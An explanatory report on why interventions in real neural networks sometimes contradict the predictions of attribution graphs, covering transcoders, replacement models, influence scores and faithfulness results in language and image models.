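# Why interventions on a real model contradict attribution-graph predictions

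## What does an attribution graph predict about an intervention?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. The graph's nodes stand for quantities that were active inside the network while it processed the text, and its edges show how strongly each quantity raised or lowered others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and several other groups have since re-implemented it. Each graph covers a single prompt, and a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) describes the graphs as execution traces. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show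 how the model adds any two numbers.

Analysts trace the graph in a simplified, easier-to-interpret copy of the network, so the graph is a hypothesis about the original. To test it, they intervene on the original network by changing one of its activations, then check whether the expected effects follow.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of such a prediction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model was given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, units labelled "Dallas" fed units labelled "Texas", which fed units that promote the word "Austin". Units for the word "capital" fed a separate group that promotes the names of capitals. The graph therefore predicted that suppressing the Dallas units would weaken the Texas units but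 leave the capital-naming units largely unchanged, because no edge ran to them from the Dallas units. Both predictions held in the real model, which began to name the capitals of other states.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, describes this kind of prediction as the aim of circuit discovery, the search for mechanisms inside networks. The predictions are sometimes wrong, and understanding why requires knowing what the simplified copy holds fixed and where the numbers on the edges come from.

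### The parts of a transformer

The networks in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, the token's embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

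x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Attribution graphs depend on this because a sum can be split into the contributions of its terms. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

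Information at one token position can affect another position only through attention, as an article in the web journal Transformer Circuits Thread points out. Each attention layer contains several heads. A head's QK ("query" and "key") circuit sets its attention pattern, the weights that determine how much the head draws on each earlier position. Its OV ("output" and "value") circuit determines what the head copies from those positions. Once the pattern is fixed, the copying is linear, so doubling the input at the source doubles the head's output at the destination.

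MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, using many neurons that respond nonlinearly to their input. Transformers also apply normalization, which divides the stream by a measure of its overall size before a layer uses it.

### Features and transcoders

Single neurons make poor nodes for a diagram. Most of them respond to many unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over several of them. Transcoders are a way round this. A transcoder is a separate, much wider network that researchers train to imitate one MLP layer, taking the same input and predicting the same output, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of its units at zero on any given token. In the notation of Dunefsky and colleagues:

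z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

predicted MLP output = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one unit, called a feature. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is the direction it detects in the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it writes back in proportion to its activation. A feature's preactivation is the number the encoder produces before ReLU or a similar function cuts it off. Training minimises the squared error of the prediction plus a multiple of the summed activations.

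Analysts label features by looking at what activates them. In the small model GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature that activates most strongly on tokens such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", and they interpreted it as a detector of Polish surnames. Such labels are often too coarse, but they make a graph readable.

Transcoders come in two main kinds. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) write only to the output of the MLP they imitate. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which Ameisen and colleagues used, have features that write to their own layer and all later ones, so the reconstruction of an MLP's output is a sum over features from that layer and all earlier ones. Their CLTs use a variant of ReLU that leaves the preactivation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The largest CLT they trained for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active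 on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%.

### Building the local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model, which this report calls the underlying model, with every MLP layer swapped for its transcoder reconstruction. Attention and normalization run as before. The replacement model only roughly matches the underlying model, because small errors in early layers alter the input to later ones, giving the transcoders inputs unlike any in their training data. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model chose the same next token as the underlying model on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. *DifFRACT* (2026) made the same swap in an image generator, replacing all 32 of the MLPs for which it had transcoders. The pictures kept their composition and general style, but textures, small objects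 and sharp edges came out wrong.

A copy that gives a different answer half the time cannot explain the original's answer, so the method corrects the copy separately for each prompt. The analyst runs the underlying model on the prompt and records, at every layer and token position, the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction of it. The copy then adds each difference back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node with outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The errors therefore stay frozen at their values for this prompt, even when an analyst changes the features upstream of them.

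The copy takes its attention patterns from the underlying model's run and holds them fixed. This freezes the QK circuits but leaves the OV circuits working, so the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the head attended there. The copy also holds the normalization denominators at their recorded values, so dividing by the size of the stream becomes multiplying by a constant.

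On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the underlying model exactly. The error constants force this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. An intervention moves both models off that point, and the paper uses the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the degree to which they then respond alike.

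Some newer graphs replace attention as well as the MLPs. Neuronpedia, a public platform for this kind of analysis, now uses a method from the research group OpenMOSS to generate graphs with attention nodes for one Qwen model. Most of the evidence on failed predictions concerns the original design, which replaces the MLPs with transcoders and freezes attention.

### Edges and what they add up to

With all of that frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own activation functions. Everything between the activation of one feature and the preactivation of a later one is linear, so a single number describes the connection. This is the virtual weight, w(s→t): the amount by which the preactivation of target t rises for each unit of activation in source s. The edge in the graph is the virtual weight times the activation that the source had on the prompt:

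edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

For two PLT features at the same token position, the direct residual-stream part of the virtual weight is the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. If a route passes through an attention head, the head's OV matrix transforms the decoder vector and the attention weight scales it. The virtual weight is the sum over all routes, including those through different heads or chains of heads. For a CLT feature, it also sums over the layers the feature writes to. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' (2025) open-source implementation, *circuit-tracer*, computes all the edges into a node with one backward pass through the model. Hanna and colleagues stress that these values are exact, given the frozen attention patterns and normalization denominators.

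In an attribution graph, a feature's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edges. The graph's basic prediction is that removing a source subtracts its edge from that sum and leaves the other edges unchanged.

In an invented example, feature A is active on an early token with activation 2, and feature C sits in a later layer on the final token. A head at the final token gives A's position an attention weight of 0.5, and its OV circuit turns each unit of A into 3 units along C's encoder direction. The virtual weight from A to C is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the edge is 2 × 1.5 = 3. An error node adds 1 to C's preactivation and the final token's embedding adds 0.5, for a total of 4.5. This exceeds C's threshold of 1, so C's activation is 4.5. C writes to the logit of the model's answer with weight 0.8.

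| Quantity (invented example) | A active | A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from A to C | 3 | 0 |
| Edge from the error node to C | 1 | 1 |
| Edge from the embedding to C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activation of C | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| C's contribution to the logit | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero. Ablating A should leave C at 1.5, still above its threshold, and lower the logit by 2.4. The predictions in the right-hand column are based on the assumptions that the error node still adds 1 after A is ablated, that the head's attention pattern stays the same, and that nothing outside the table changes in response.

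### Influence

Nobody can do this arithmetic by eye on a real graph. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, and most effects of interest run along many paths at once. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute a summary score for each pair of nodes, the influence of one on the other. They replace every edge by its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The rescaled edges form a matrix, **A** (the letter has nothing to do with feature A in the example). Its entries are the strengths of one-step paths. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the two-step paths, a further multiplication gives the three-step paths, and the influence matrix adds them all up:

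B = **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = (I − **A**)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The series is finite because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can be longer than the graph's depth.

In the invented example, A supplies 3 of the 4.5 units that enter C, so its share is 0.67. The error node's share is 0.22 and the embedding's is 0.11. If C is the only node feeding the logit, its share of the logit's input is 1, and A's influence on the logit is 0.67 × 1 = 0.67. Ablating A also removes 67% of C's activation, so in this case A's influence equals the relative effect of ablating it.

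The agreement depends on every edge being positive. Influence ignores signs, so two paths that would cancel in a real intervention both count as contributions. It is also a unitless share, so it doesn't predict how much a logit will move. It ranks nodes by importance, and pruning relies on that ranking. Analysts usually inspect the pruned graph, and the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues remove about nine in ten nodes while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

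### Sign, ranking and size

"The intervention agreed with the graph" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. The weakest is that the effect has the predicted sign, for example that ablating A lowers the logit. Case studies mostly check this. Ameisen and colleagues typically suppress a supernode, a group of features with similar roles, and see whether other supernodes go up or down as the diagram suggests. They describe this validation as very coarse and say that the graphs in principle make much finer predictions than such experiments can test.

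An attribution graph can correctly predict which route an intervention will weaken without reliably predicting the model's answer. In one published example, Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two routes, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a final 6 weakened the last-digit route and left the other mostly intact, as the graph implied. The model then answered 98, which ends in the digit one would expect if it had added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

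An attribution graph also predicts which interventions will have larger effects, which is a stronger claim. In the example, removing A should lower the logit by more than removing the embedding's contribution to C, which is only 0.4. To test this ranking across a whole graph, analysts ablate many features and compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and observed effects, which compares their order but not their magnitudes. Ameisen and colleagues used this correlation to compare influence with the measured effect of one feature on another.

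Size is the most demanding prediction. The graph predicts a fall of 2.4, so a fall of 0.6 would contradict it even though the sign is right. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs over whole conversations from sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations and are related to transcoders. It compares edge weights with the observed change in the target's preactivation over 36,000 interventions, and reports both a Spearman correlation, which measures agreement in ranking, and a Pearson correlation, which is high when observed effects are proportional to predicted ones. Testing the predicted sizes requires comparing the magnitudes directly, because the Pearson correlation would be perfect even if every effect were a quarter of its predicted size.

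### Two gaps between the graph and the model

A prediction read off a graph has to survive two transitions before it holds for the underlying model.

The graph and the local replacement model can give different predictions because the graph is linear throughout, while the local replacement model still has a threshold in every feature. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which traces graphs in a model that handles both images and text, lists the ReLUs among the components frozen at their values on the prompt and describes the result as linear only around that input. In the invented example, the threshold made no difference because C stayed above 1. But researchers often set features to negative values to get a visible effect. If the analyst sets A to −2 instead of 0, C's incoming edges sum to −1.5, and plain addition predicts that the logit will fall by 4.8. In the local replacement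 model, C switches off and the logit falls by 3.6. A feature that was silent on the prompt, and so has no node in the graph, may also cross its threshold and become active.

The other gap is between the local replacement model and the underlying model. The underlying model recomputes the normalization denominators that the replacement model holds fixed, and the attention patterns too unless the analyst pins them. Instead of error constants, it has MLP layers whose full output may change in ways that neither the features nor the constants capture. The transcoder may also have learned to produce the right outputs through a different computation from the one the MLPs perform, in which case the graph can accurately describe a computation that the underlying model doesn't use.

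An analyst can distinguish the two sources of error by making the same change in the local replacement model and the underlying model. Thresholds cause any difference between the graph's arithmetic and the local replacement model's result. If the two models' results differ, some part of the local replacement model does not match the underlying model faithfully.

That second comparison also makes interventions useful as evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a graph explains the substitute, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful. The features in an intervention belong to the transcoder, but the effect comes from the original model's output. This makes the check partly independent of the substitute, because a substitute that misrepresents the original will tend to predict effects that never appear. The degree of independence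 depends on which effect one looks at.

### Why knock-on effects are the real test

To change a feature in the underlying model, the analyst computes how the new activation would change the feature's output and adds that change to the output of the corresponding MLP. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes this method for PLTs, whose features each write to one layer. CLT features write to many layers, and adding the change at each of them can count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, take the MLP outputs in that range from the undisturbed run, add only the change in the chosen feature's output, and hold the results fixed. The model then runs freely from the end of the range. Because the MLP outputs inside the range are fixed, knock-on effects, which reach their target through at least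 one intermediate feature, appear only after the range.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment in this way on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They multiplied the Texas features by −4, set the California features to ten times their values on a matching prompt about Oakland, and held the MLP outputs in layers 16 to 21 fixed. The model's top answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%.

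With attention patterns frozen, part of any such experiment is bound to succeed. In the invented example, ablating A to test its edge to C subtracts 2 times A's decoder vector from the residual stream. The head passes on half of that, its OV circuit multiplies it by 3, and the output of C's encoder falls by 3. The edge was calculated from the same decoder, attention weight, OV circuit and encoder, so the experiment largely repeats the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed if the patched range extends to the target's own layer. If the range stops earlier, the layers in between can react and add their own changes.

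Beyond C, the prediction depends on the transcoder's accuracy, because the underlying model contains an MLP layer and no feature C. The analyst computes "the activation of C" by applying C's encoder to the residual stream. When the stream changes, the MLP's neurons determine how the layer responds. The transcoder approximates this response as 3 units less of C's decoder vector, and the predicted fall of 2.4 in the logit depends on that approximation.

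Hanna and Ameisen measured how much an effect can depend on such intermediate steps. They studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a noun they have not yet produced. In the graphs, features for a planned word such as "accountant" feed features that promote "an", and these raise the logit of "an". The planned-word features could instead have acted on the logit directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planned-word features while freezing all the others, which blocks every indirect effect. Ablating the planned-word features then did less damage than without freezing, and boosting them, which had helped a great deal without freezing, hurt about as often as it helped. The effect therefore depends on intermediate features, but the experiment does not establish that these are the "an"-promoting features in the graphs, because it froze all the intermediate features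 together.

Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways that effects beyond the patched range can differ from the graph's predictions. A direct effect may be real, but mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm it. A multi-step effect may not exist in the underlying model. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, which the patching does not guarantee. In the invented example, the fall of 2.4 in the logit is the figure to check, because the fall of 3 in C would occur almost regardless of whether the graph was right.

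## How often, and by how much, do the predictions fail?

How often an attribution graph's predictions fail depends on the kind of prediction tested, and nobody has measured an overall failure rate. When researchers ablate features one at a time, the graphs rank the effects in roughly the right order but predict their sizes much less accurately, especially for effects that pass through several layers.

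### Ranking the effects of ablations

Most of the systematic evidence on language models comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who used their 18-layer research model. They first checked whether a feature's influence on the output predicts how much the output changes when the feature is removed. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature, using constrained patching over various ranges of layers. They measured the change in the output as a KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and correlated it with three predictors on logarithmic scales. Influence was the best predictor, followed by the feature's direct edge to the logit and then its activation. Following multi-step paths therefore adds information that direct edges miss, although both baselines are crude and easy to beat.

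In a second test, Ameisen and colleagues again ablated every feature on 20 prompts, this time measuring the effects on downstream features. The patched range started at the layer the ablated feature reads from and ended two layers later. They divided each effect by the target feature's original activation and took the absolute value, because influence is also unsigned. The Spearman correlation between influence and effect averaged 0.72.

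We can roughly convert a rank correlation into a failure rate. If we pick two source–target pairs at random and use influence to guess which ablation has the larger effect, a correlation of 0.72 means the guess is wrong about 24% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This assumes the two rankings are related like those of two jointly normal variables.

In the published scatter plots, which cover three prompts, points in the lower right are pairs with high influence where the ablation did almost nothing. Either the path in the graph doesn't exist in the underlying model, or something compensated for the ablation. Ameisen and colleagues mention that components inactive on the prompt may switch on and dampen the effect. Points in the upper left are pairs with low influence where the ablation had a large effect, so the graph is missing a route. Both corners contain few points, and most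 of the disagreement is scatter around the diagonal.

Some points in the lower right may not be contradictions. Suppose that in the invented example A also drives a new feature D, which has no other input and subtracts 2.5 from C. C's inputs are now 3 from A, −2.5 from D, 1 from the error node and 0.5 from the embedding, for a total of 2. Ablating A removes both the 3 and the −2.5, so C falls only to 1.5, a loss of 25%. Influence adds the two routes together, 3/7 for the direct edge and 2.5/7 for the path through D, which gives 0.79. The point lands well below the diagonal even though the drop in C is exactly what the signed edges predict.

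Other features of the test favour the graph. Targets one or two layers above the source lie inside the patched range, where the direct effect is certain to appear, and attention stays frozen throughout. The 0.72 therefore measures how well influence ranks effects under fairly favourable conditions.

### Direction and size, layer by layer

The correlation does not measure whether an effect has the right size. To test that, Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model with the underlying model. They made the same change to both at a single token position, then subtracted the original activations from the changed ones at each later layer. This gave them a list of numbers for each model showing how the change had spread. They froze attention patterns in both models, so the comparison leaves out any failure caused by changes in attention.

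The researchers tried three kinds of change: adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random direction, and altering a feature further upstream. They consider the last the most realistic, because a random direction may fall where the model is barely active, and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder directions.

Two numbers summarise the match. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two changes and equals 1 if they point the same way. Normalised mean squared error also takes account of size. One layer after the intervention, cosine similarity was about 0.8 and normalised error about 0.4. If *c* is the cosine and *r* is the size of the replacement model's change divided by the size of the real one, and the error is scaled by the real change, then

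normalised error = r² − 2rc + 1

When *c* is 0.8, the error is at least 0.36 for any *r*. An error of 0.4 is close to that minimum, so most of the mismatch at this distance is in direction.

The errors compound further downstream. The predicted direction of the change worsens gradually, but its size can be catastrophically wrong, in the paper's own word. For example, if the cosine has dropped to 0.5 and the replacement model's change is three times too large (invented figures), the formula gives an error of 9 − 3 + 1 = 7, while predicting no change gives an error of 1. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the size errors, because the sizes are wrong even where the directions still agree.

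Larger CLTs did not predict the effects of interventions any better. The decay in direction was much the same for CLTs of every size, with signs of slightly lower faithfulness in the largest, and errors in magnitude were worse for larger CLTs. Yet larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately on ordinary text. Accuracy on undisturbed activations therefore seems to be a poor guide to how the replacement model responds to a disturbance, at least over the range of sizes tested.

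Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) had broadly similar cosine similarities. PLTs had lower normalised error than CLTs one layer after the intervention, but in the largest PLT replacement models the error grew slightly faster over the following layers. Ameisen and colleagues think this may be because paths through a CLT are shorter, and each extra step can add error.

These results look much worse than a correlation of 0.72, but the two tests measure different things. The rank correlation doesn't account for size and covers only features active on the prompt, whereas the layer-by-layer comparison covers the whole residual stream, including changes that those features don't capture. Ameisen and colleagues describe predictive power as reasonably good a few layers downstream and much worse many layers downstream.

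### Single ablations in unmodified image models

*DifFRACT* applied a similar pairwise test to FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in four passes through the network. The graphs cover a part of the network that has a text stream, which processes the prompt, and an image stream, which processes patches of the picture. Each graph explains one feature in one stream on one pass.

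The test used 86 graphs. In each, the researchers selected the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They ablated these one at a time in the original model by subtracting the feature's contribution from the MLP output at one position, then measured the change in the preactivation of each of the other 29. This gave 870 pairs per graph and nearly 75,000 in all. They held nothing fixed after the ablation, so attention, normalization and all later MLPs could respond.

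The correlations were somewhat lower than in the language model, and ranged from 0.32 to 0.90 across individual graphs. The researchers later repeated the test on two other image generators, using 80 graphs for each. The last column of the table uses the same rough conversion as before.

| Test | Held fixed during the ablation | Mean Spearman correlation | Larger effect guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
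| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer language model | Attention; MLP outputs in three layers | 0.72 | 76% |
| *DifFRACT*, FLUX.1[schnell], graphs of image features | Nothing | 0.68 | 74% |
| *DifFRACT*, FLUX.1[schnell], graphs of text features | Nothing | 0.55 | 69% |
| *DifFRACT*, FLUX.1[dev], graphs of image features | Nothing | 0.62 | 72% |
| *DifFRACT*, SD3.5-medium, graphs of image features | Nothing | 0.58 | 71% |

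The rows aren't strictly comparable because the models and transcoders differ, and *DifFRACT* tested only the most influential features in each graph, while Ameisen and colleagues tested all of them. The 86 graphs come from *DifFRACT*'s own case studies, so they aren't a random sample, although nobody hand-picked the pairs within them. Still, it is notable that the ranking holds up at all when the whole network can change in response to the intervention.

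Pearson correlations were higher, averaging 0.77 for graphs of image features and 0.74 for graphs of text features. The scatter plots show that this is because a few pairs with very high influence line up well with their measured effects and dominate the Pearson correlation. Among pairs with low or middling influence, two with the same predicted value can have actual effects that differ by a factor of ten or more. *DifFRACT* attributes the ordering of such pairs to noise. That may be right for the smallest effects, where rounding matters. But a network with a fixed prompt and random seed gives essentially the same response every time, so a tenfold difference between two ablations is mostly a real difference that the graph failed to predict.

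An analyst can trust the strongest connections in a graph more than the rest. But this evidence doesn't test predictions of an effect's absolute size, because influence has no units to compare with the measured effects.

### Changing what the image shows

*DifFRACT* also tested hypotheses drawn from the graphs by changing features and checking the final image. In ten experiments, annotators compared an ordinary image with one generated from the same random seed after an intervention. They answered a fixed question, such as whether the cat was still there, without knowing which intervention they were judging. They labelled 4,099 items, with three annotators per item in five experiments and one in the other five.

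Several predictions held up. The graphs draw mostly on the text stream in the first pass and mostly on the image stream in the last, so changing text features should work only early. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two passes removed the cat from 72% of images, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none. In another experiment, the prompt put a red object on the left. Suppressing the features for "left" and boosting those for "right" moved the object to the right in 85% of images. The reverse intervention, which should change nothing because the object is already on the left, did not change the layout in 97.5% of images.

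The failures show more about what the graphs miss. With the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the graph of a feature for blue contained a few weak red features from the text stream. If these features are why colours sometimes leak from one object to another, amplifying them should turn the cup red. Across 16 similar prompts, amplification at the lower of two strengths turned the blue object red in only 25% of images. More often, in 62.5% of images, it turned the surroundings red. For some random seeds of the apple-and-cup prompt, the graph lacked the red features, and the intervention coloured the background but left the cup blue.

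In a counting experiment, for example, the predictions had the right ranking but the wrong values. The researchers asked for five objects and amplified the features for different number words.

| Amplified number word | Mean number of objects |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Amplifying a larger number always produced more objects than amplifying a smaller one. But amplifying "five", the number already in the prompt, moved the count away from five, and amplifying "four" increased it slightly. The graphs partly explain this. On a prompt for five apples, features for two, three, four, six and seven were active along with those for five, so the text stream doesn't represent the number precisely. That makes an imprecise count plausible, but doesn't predict one of 6.44.

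A third failure is visible only when the results are split by prompt. FLUX tends to draw some objects in their usual red whatever colour the prompt requests. The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three text features that the graph showed feeding it. Over eight prompts with 30 seeds each, the share of images with the requested colour rose from 36% to 82%, but 14% of the objects became unrecognisable. Nearly all of that damage came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where the intervention destroyed the object on all 30 seeds. The text features carried some of what makes a strawberry recognisable, as well as its colour. The graph correctly showed that they fed the red feature, but it covered only the causes of that feature, so it could not show the text features' other effects.

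Two other disappointing results don't really count against the graphs. Amplifying features for emptiness on prompts such as "a room without a cat" removed the cat in 12.5% of images, against 8.75% without the intervention. Suppressing features for roundness did not help produce the square bicycle wheels requested in the prompt. In both cases the researchers found the features by comparing prompts, and expected an effect because of what the features seemed to mean. No edge in a graph showed that the emptiness features reached the part of the network that draws the cat.

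*DifFRACT*'s case studies came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs. The researchers kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. The list therefore includes failures as well as successes, but its failure rate is not an estimate of how often graphs fail in general.

### Redirecting a language model's answer

The largest set of interventions on a language model comes from Birardi and Paulo (2026), who ran 44,596 of them on Gemma-2 2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. Their method automatically groups a graph's features into supernodes by how each feature responds to a few short prompts about the concepts involved. They then try to swap one answer for another. On a prompt about the state containing an Ohio city, for example, they suppress the features for that city, Ohio and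 Ohio's capital, and amplify the matching features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The swap succeeds if the first token of "Austin" appears in the model's continuation. They leave attention free to change during the interventions.

Swaps between US state capitals succeeded in 72.8% of 2,450 attempts. The success rate was 77.8% for naming a book's author from one of its characters, 41.7% for naming a company's founder, and 18.9% for giving a painter's first name. Random groups of features, matched for number and layer, succeeded in 0.7% of the capital swaps and at most 7.6% of swaps in any domain.

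These are best-case figures, because a swap counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the three concepts, and searched for a better amplification strength if the default of 20 failed. The random groups went through a comparable search, so searching alone cannot explain the success of the labelled groups. At least one version of the intervention worked for 72.8% of capital swaps, and none worked for the other 27.2%. Many of the failures were swaps to Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska, which hardly ever worked. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the model gives these states' capitals a low probability to begin with.

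Swaps using features picked by influence alone, ignoring the labels, succeeded for only 4.2% of the capital pairs. In a smaller comparison with Austin as the target and 49 other states as sources, influence-picked features succeeded at most 6 times, against 40 for the automatic supernodes and 38 for supernodes labelled by a person. The influence-picked features had more total influence than the automatic supernodes.

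This is consistent with the finding that influence predicts the effect of ablation, because a feature can have a large effect on the output without having the desired one. Features for "capital" or "name a city" matter on every prompt in the set, so they should have high influence, yet amplifying them does not favour Austin over Columbus. Influence indicates how much the output depends on a feature, but an analyst also needs the labels and the signed edges to predict which way the output will move.

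Hanna and Ameisen found a more direct match between influence and intervention when they studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an". When a model correctly chose "an", more of the graph's total influence passed through the features for the planned noun than when it got the word wrong. For "a", the pattern was weaker and reversed. Ablating the planned-noun features harmed performance when the right word was "an" but made almost no difference when it was "a". The models choose "a" by default, so they need the noun mainly to override that choice. About as many planned-noun features were active on "a" prompts as on "an" prompts, so a graph for an "a" prompt could easily mislead an analyst who looked only at the features' labels.

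The same study had less success with rhyming couplets. In the graphs, features for a rhyme sound were active at the end of the first line and influenced the choice of the last word in the second. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed those features and boosted the features for a different sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Even the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, rhymes only about 60% of the time without intervention, so the shortfall is smaller than it looks. The rule for finding rhyme features also missed a fair number of them, so it is hard to tell whether the graph or the selection of features caused the failures.

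### The answer that should have been 92

Some mismatches are small, specific and unexplained. The best-known example comes from Haiku adding 36 and 59. Suppressing the features for a final 6 gave the expected 98, but suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 instead of 92.

How serious this is depends on what we take the prediction to be. The graph implies that either intervention should mainly disturb the last digit, and both answers fit that because they stay in the nineties. That the model then doubles the remaining digit is an extra assumption. The experiment flipped the features to the negative of their original values, which is not the same as replacing a 9 with a 6. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into this sort of numerology, and their warning applies equally to both answers, even though 98 fits the doubling assumption and 91 doesn't.

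Still, a complete and accurate graph ought to account for the 1. The edges into the final-digit features have definite values, so in principle an analyst could work out which digit should result from the change. Ameisen and colleagues don't establish why it was 1. Other interventions on the same sum gave less precise answers, which are easier to reconcile with the graph. Suppressing the features that combine a final 6 with a final 9 spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the later features for sums ending in 95 spread it more widely, perhaps because features for the approximate sum were still active.

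### Why case studies succeed anyway

Published case studies mostly report that interventions agree with the graph, which is hard to reconcile with errors that compound over layers. Ameisen and colleagues note this tension. Much of it arises because the tests are coarse. Case studies typically change whole supernodes, check only the signs of the effects, and use whichever layer gives the largest effect.

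Choosing the layer where a constrained patch ends helps because a patch that ends too late overwrites the downstream effects the analyst wants to see, while one that ends elsewhere may catch only part of the feature's output. But a graph makes predictions about every layer, and reporting only the most favourable layer leaves the predictions for the others untested. Analysts often choose the strength of the intervention too. In a case study of the model completing an acronym, flipping the sign of one supernode's activation barely changed the output, but an effect appeared when Ameisen and colleagues increased the strength to −5. A weak effect was expected because the supernode contained a single feature and acted on the output only indirectly. The stronger intervention confirmed that the connection exists but did not test how strong it is.

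Checking only whether a supernode went up or down ignores the size of the change, which the replacement model predicts worst. In the layer-by-layer comparison, the model predicted direction far more accurately than size, so this test would pass in many cases where the predicted size was off by a large factor.

Some validation is coarser still. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* swapped features for Mars with features for Earth and saw the output change to match. The researchers ran all their interventions with transcoders already in place of the model's MLPs, and judged the results by inspection. Such an experiment can show that an analyst has read the graph correctly, but it cannot reveal a difference between the transcoders and the original MLPs.

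Individual errors also partly cancel when features are grouped. In the invented example, suppose A is split into six features with the same role, each responsible for 0.4 of the predicted fall of 2.4 in the logit. Suppose also that each feature's true effect differs from the prediction by a random, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A feature tested alone will move the logit in the wrong direction about 21% of the time. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the whole group is √6 × 0.5, or about 1.2, against a predicted effect of 2.4, so the group will move the logit in the wrong direction only about 2.5% of the time. A graph can therefore be quite reliable about supernodes even when it is unreliable about single features. The cancellation fails when the features share the same error, for instance if they all reach the output through one attention head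 and suppressing them makes that head attend somewhere else.

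## Could the intervention be at fault rather than the graph?

An intervention can contradict a sound attribution graph for two reasons. The intervention may change more or less of the model than the analyst intended, or the analyst may compare the result with a prediction that doesn't follow from the graph. Either mistake looks like an error in the graph until someone examines the test.

### Changing a feature that writes to several layers

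Ameisen and colleagues warn that removing a CLT feature in the obvious way, by running the model and subtracting the feature's output at every layer it writes to, can count the same effect twice.

Suppose that in the invented example A is a CLT feature in layer 1 that writes to layers 2 and 3, and that each of those layers supplies half of the edge to C, or 1.5. In the underlying model, the layer 3 MLP might produce its 1.5 only in response to what the layer 2 MLP writes. Subtracting A's output at layer 2 then removes both halves, so C loses the full 3. If the analyst also subtracts A's output at layer 3, C loses another 1.5. Its preactivation falls to 0 instead of from 4.5 to 1.5, so C switches off and the logit drops by 3.6 instead of the 2.4 that the graph correctly predicted.

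Constrained patching avoids this because it fixes both layers' MLP outputs in advance. The table compares three ways of ablating A, both when the layer 3 MLP relies on the layer 2 output and when it doesn't.

| Fall in C's preactivation (invented example; the graph predicts 3) | Layer 3 relies on layer 2 | Layer 3 does not rely on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract A's output at both layers as the model runs | 4.5 | 3 |
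| Fix both layers' outputs in advance | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract A's output at layer 2 only | 3 | 1.5 |

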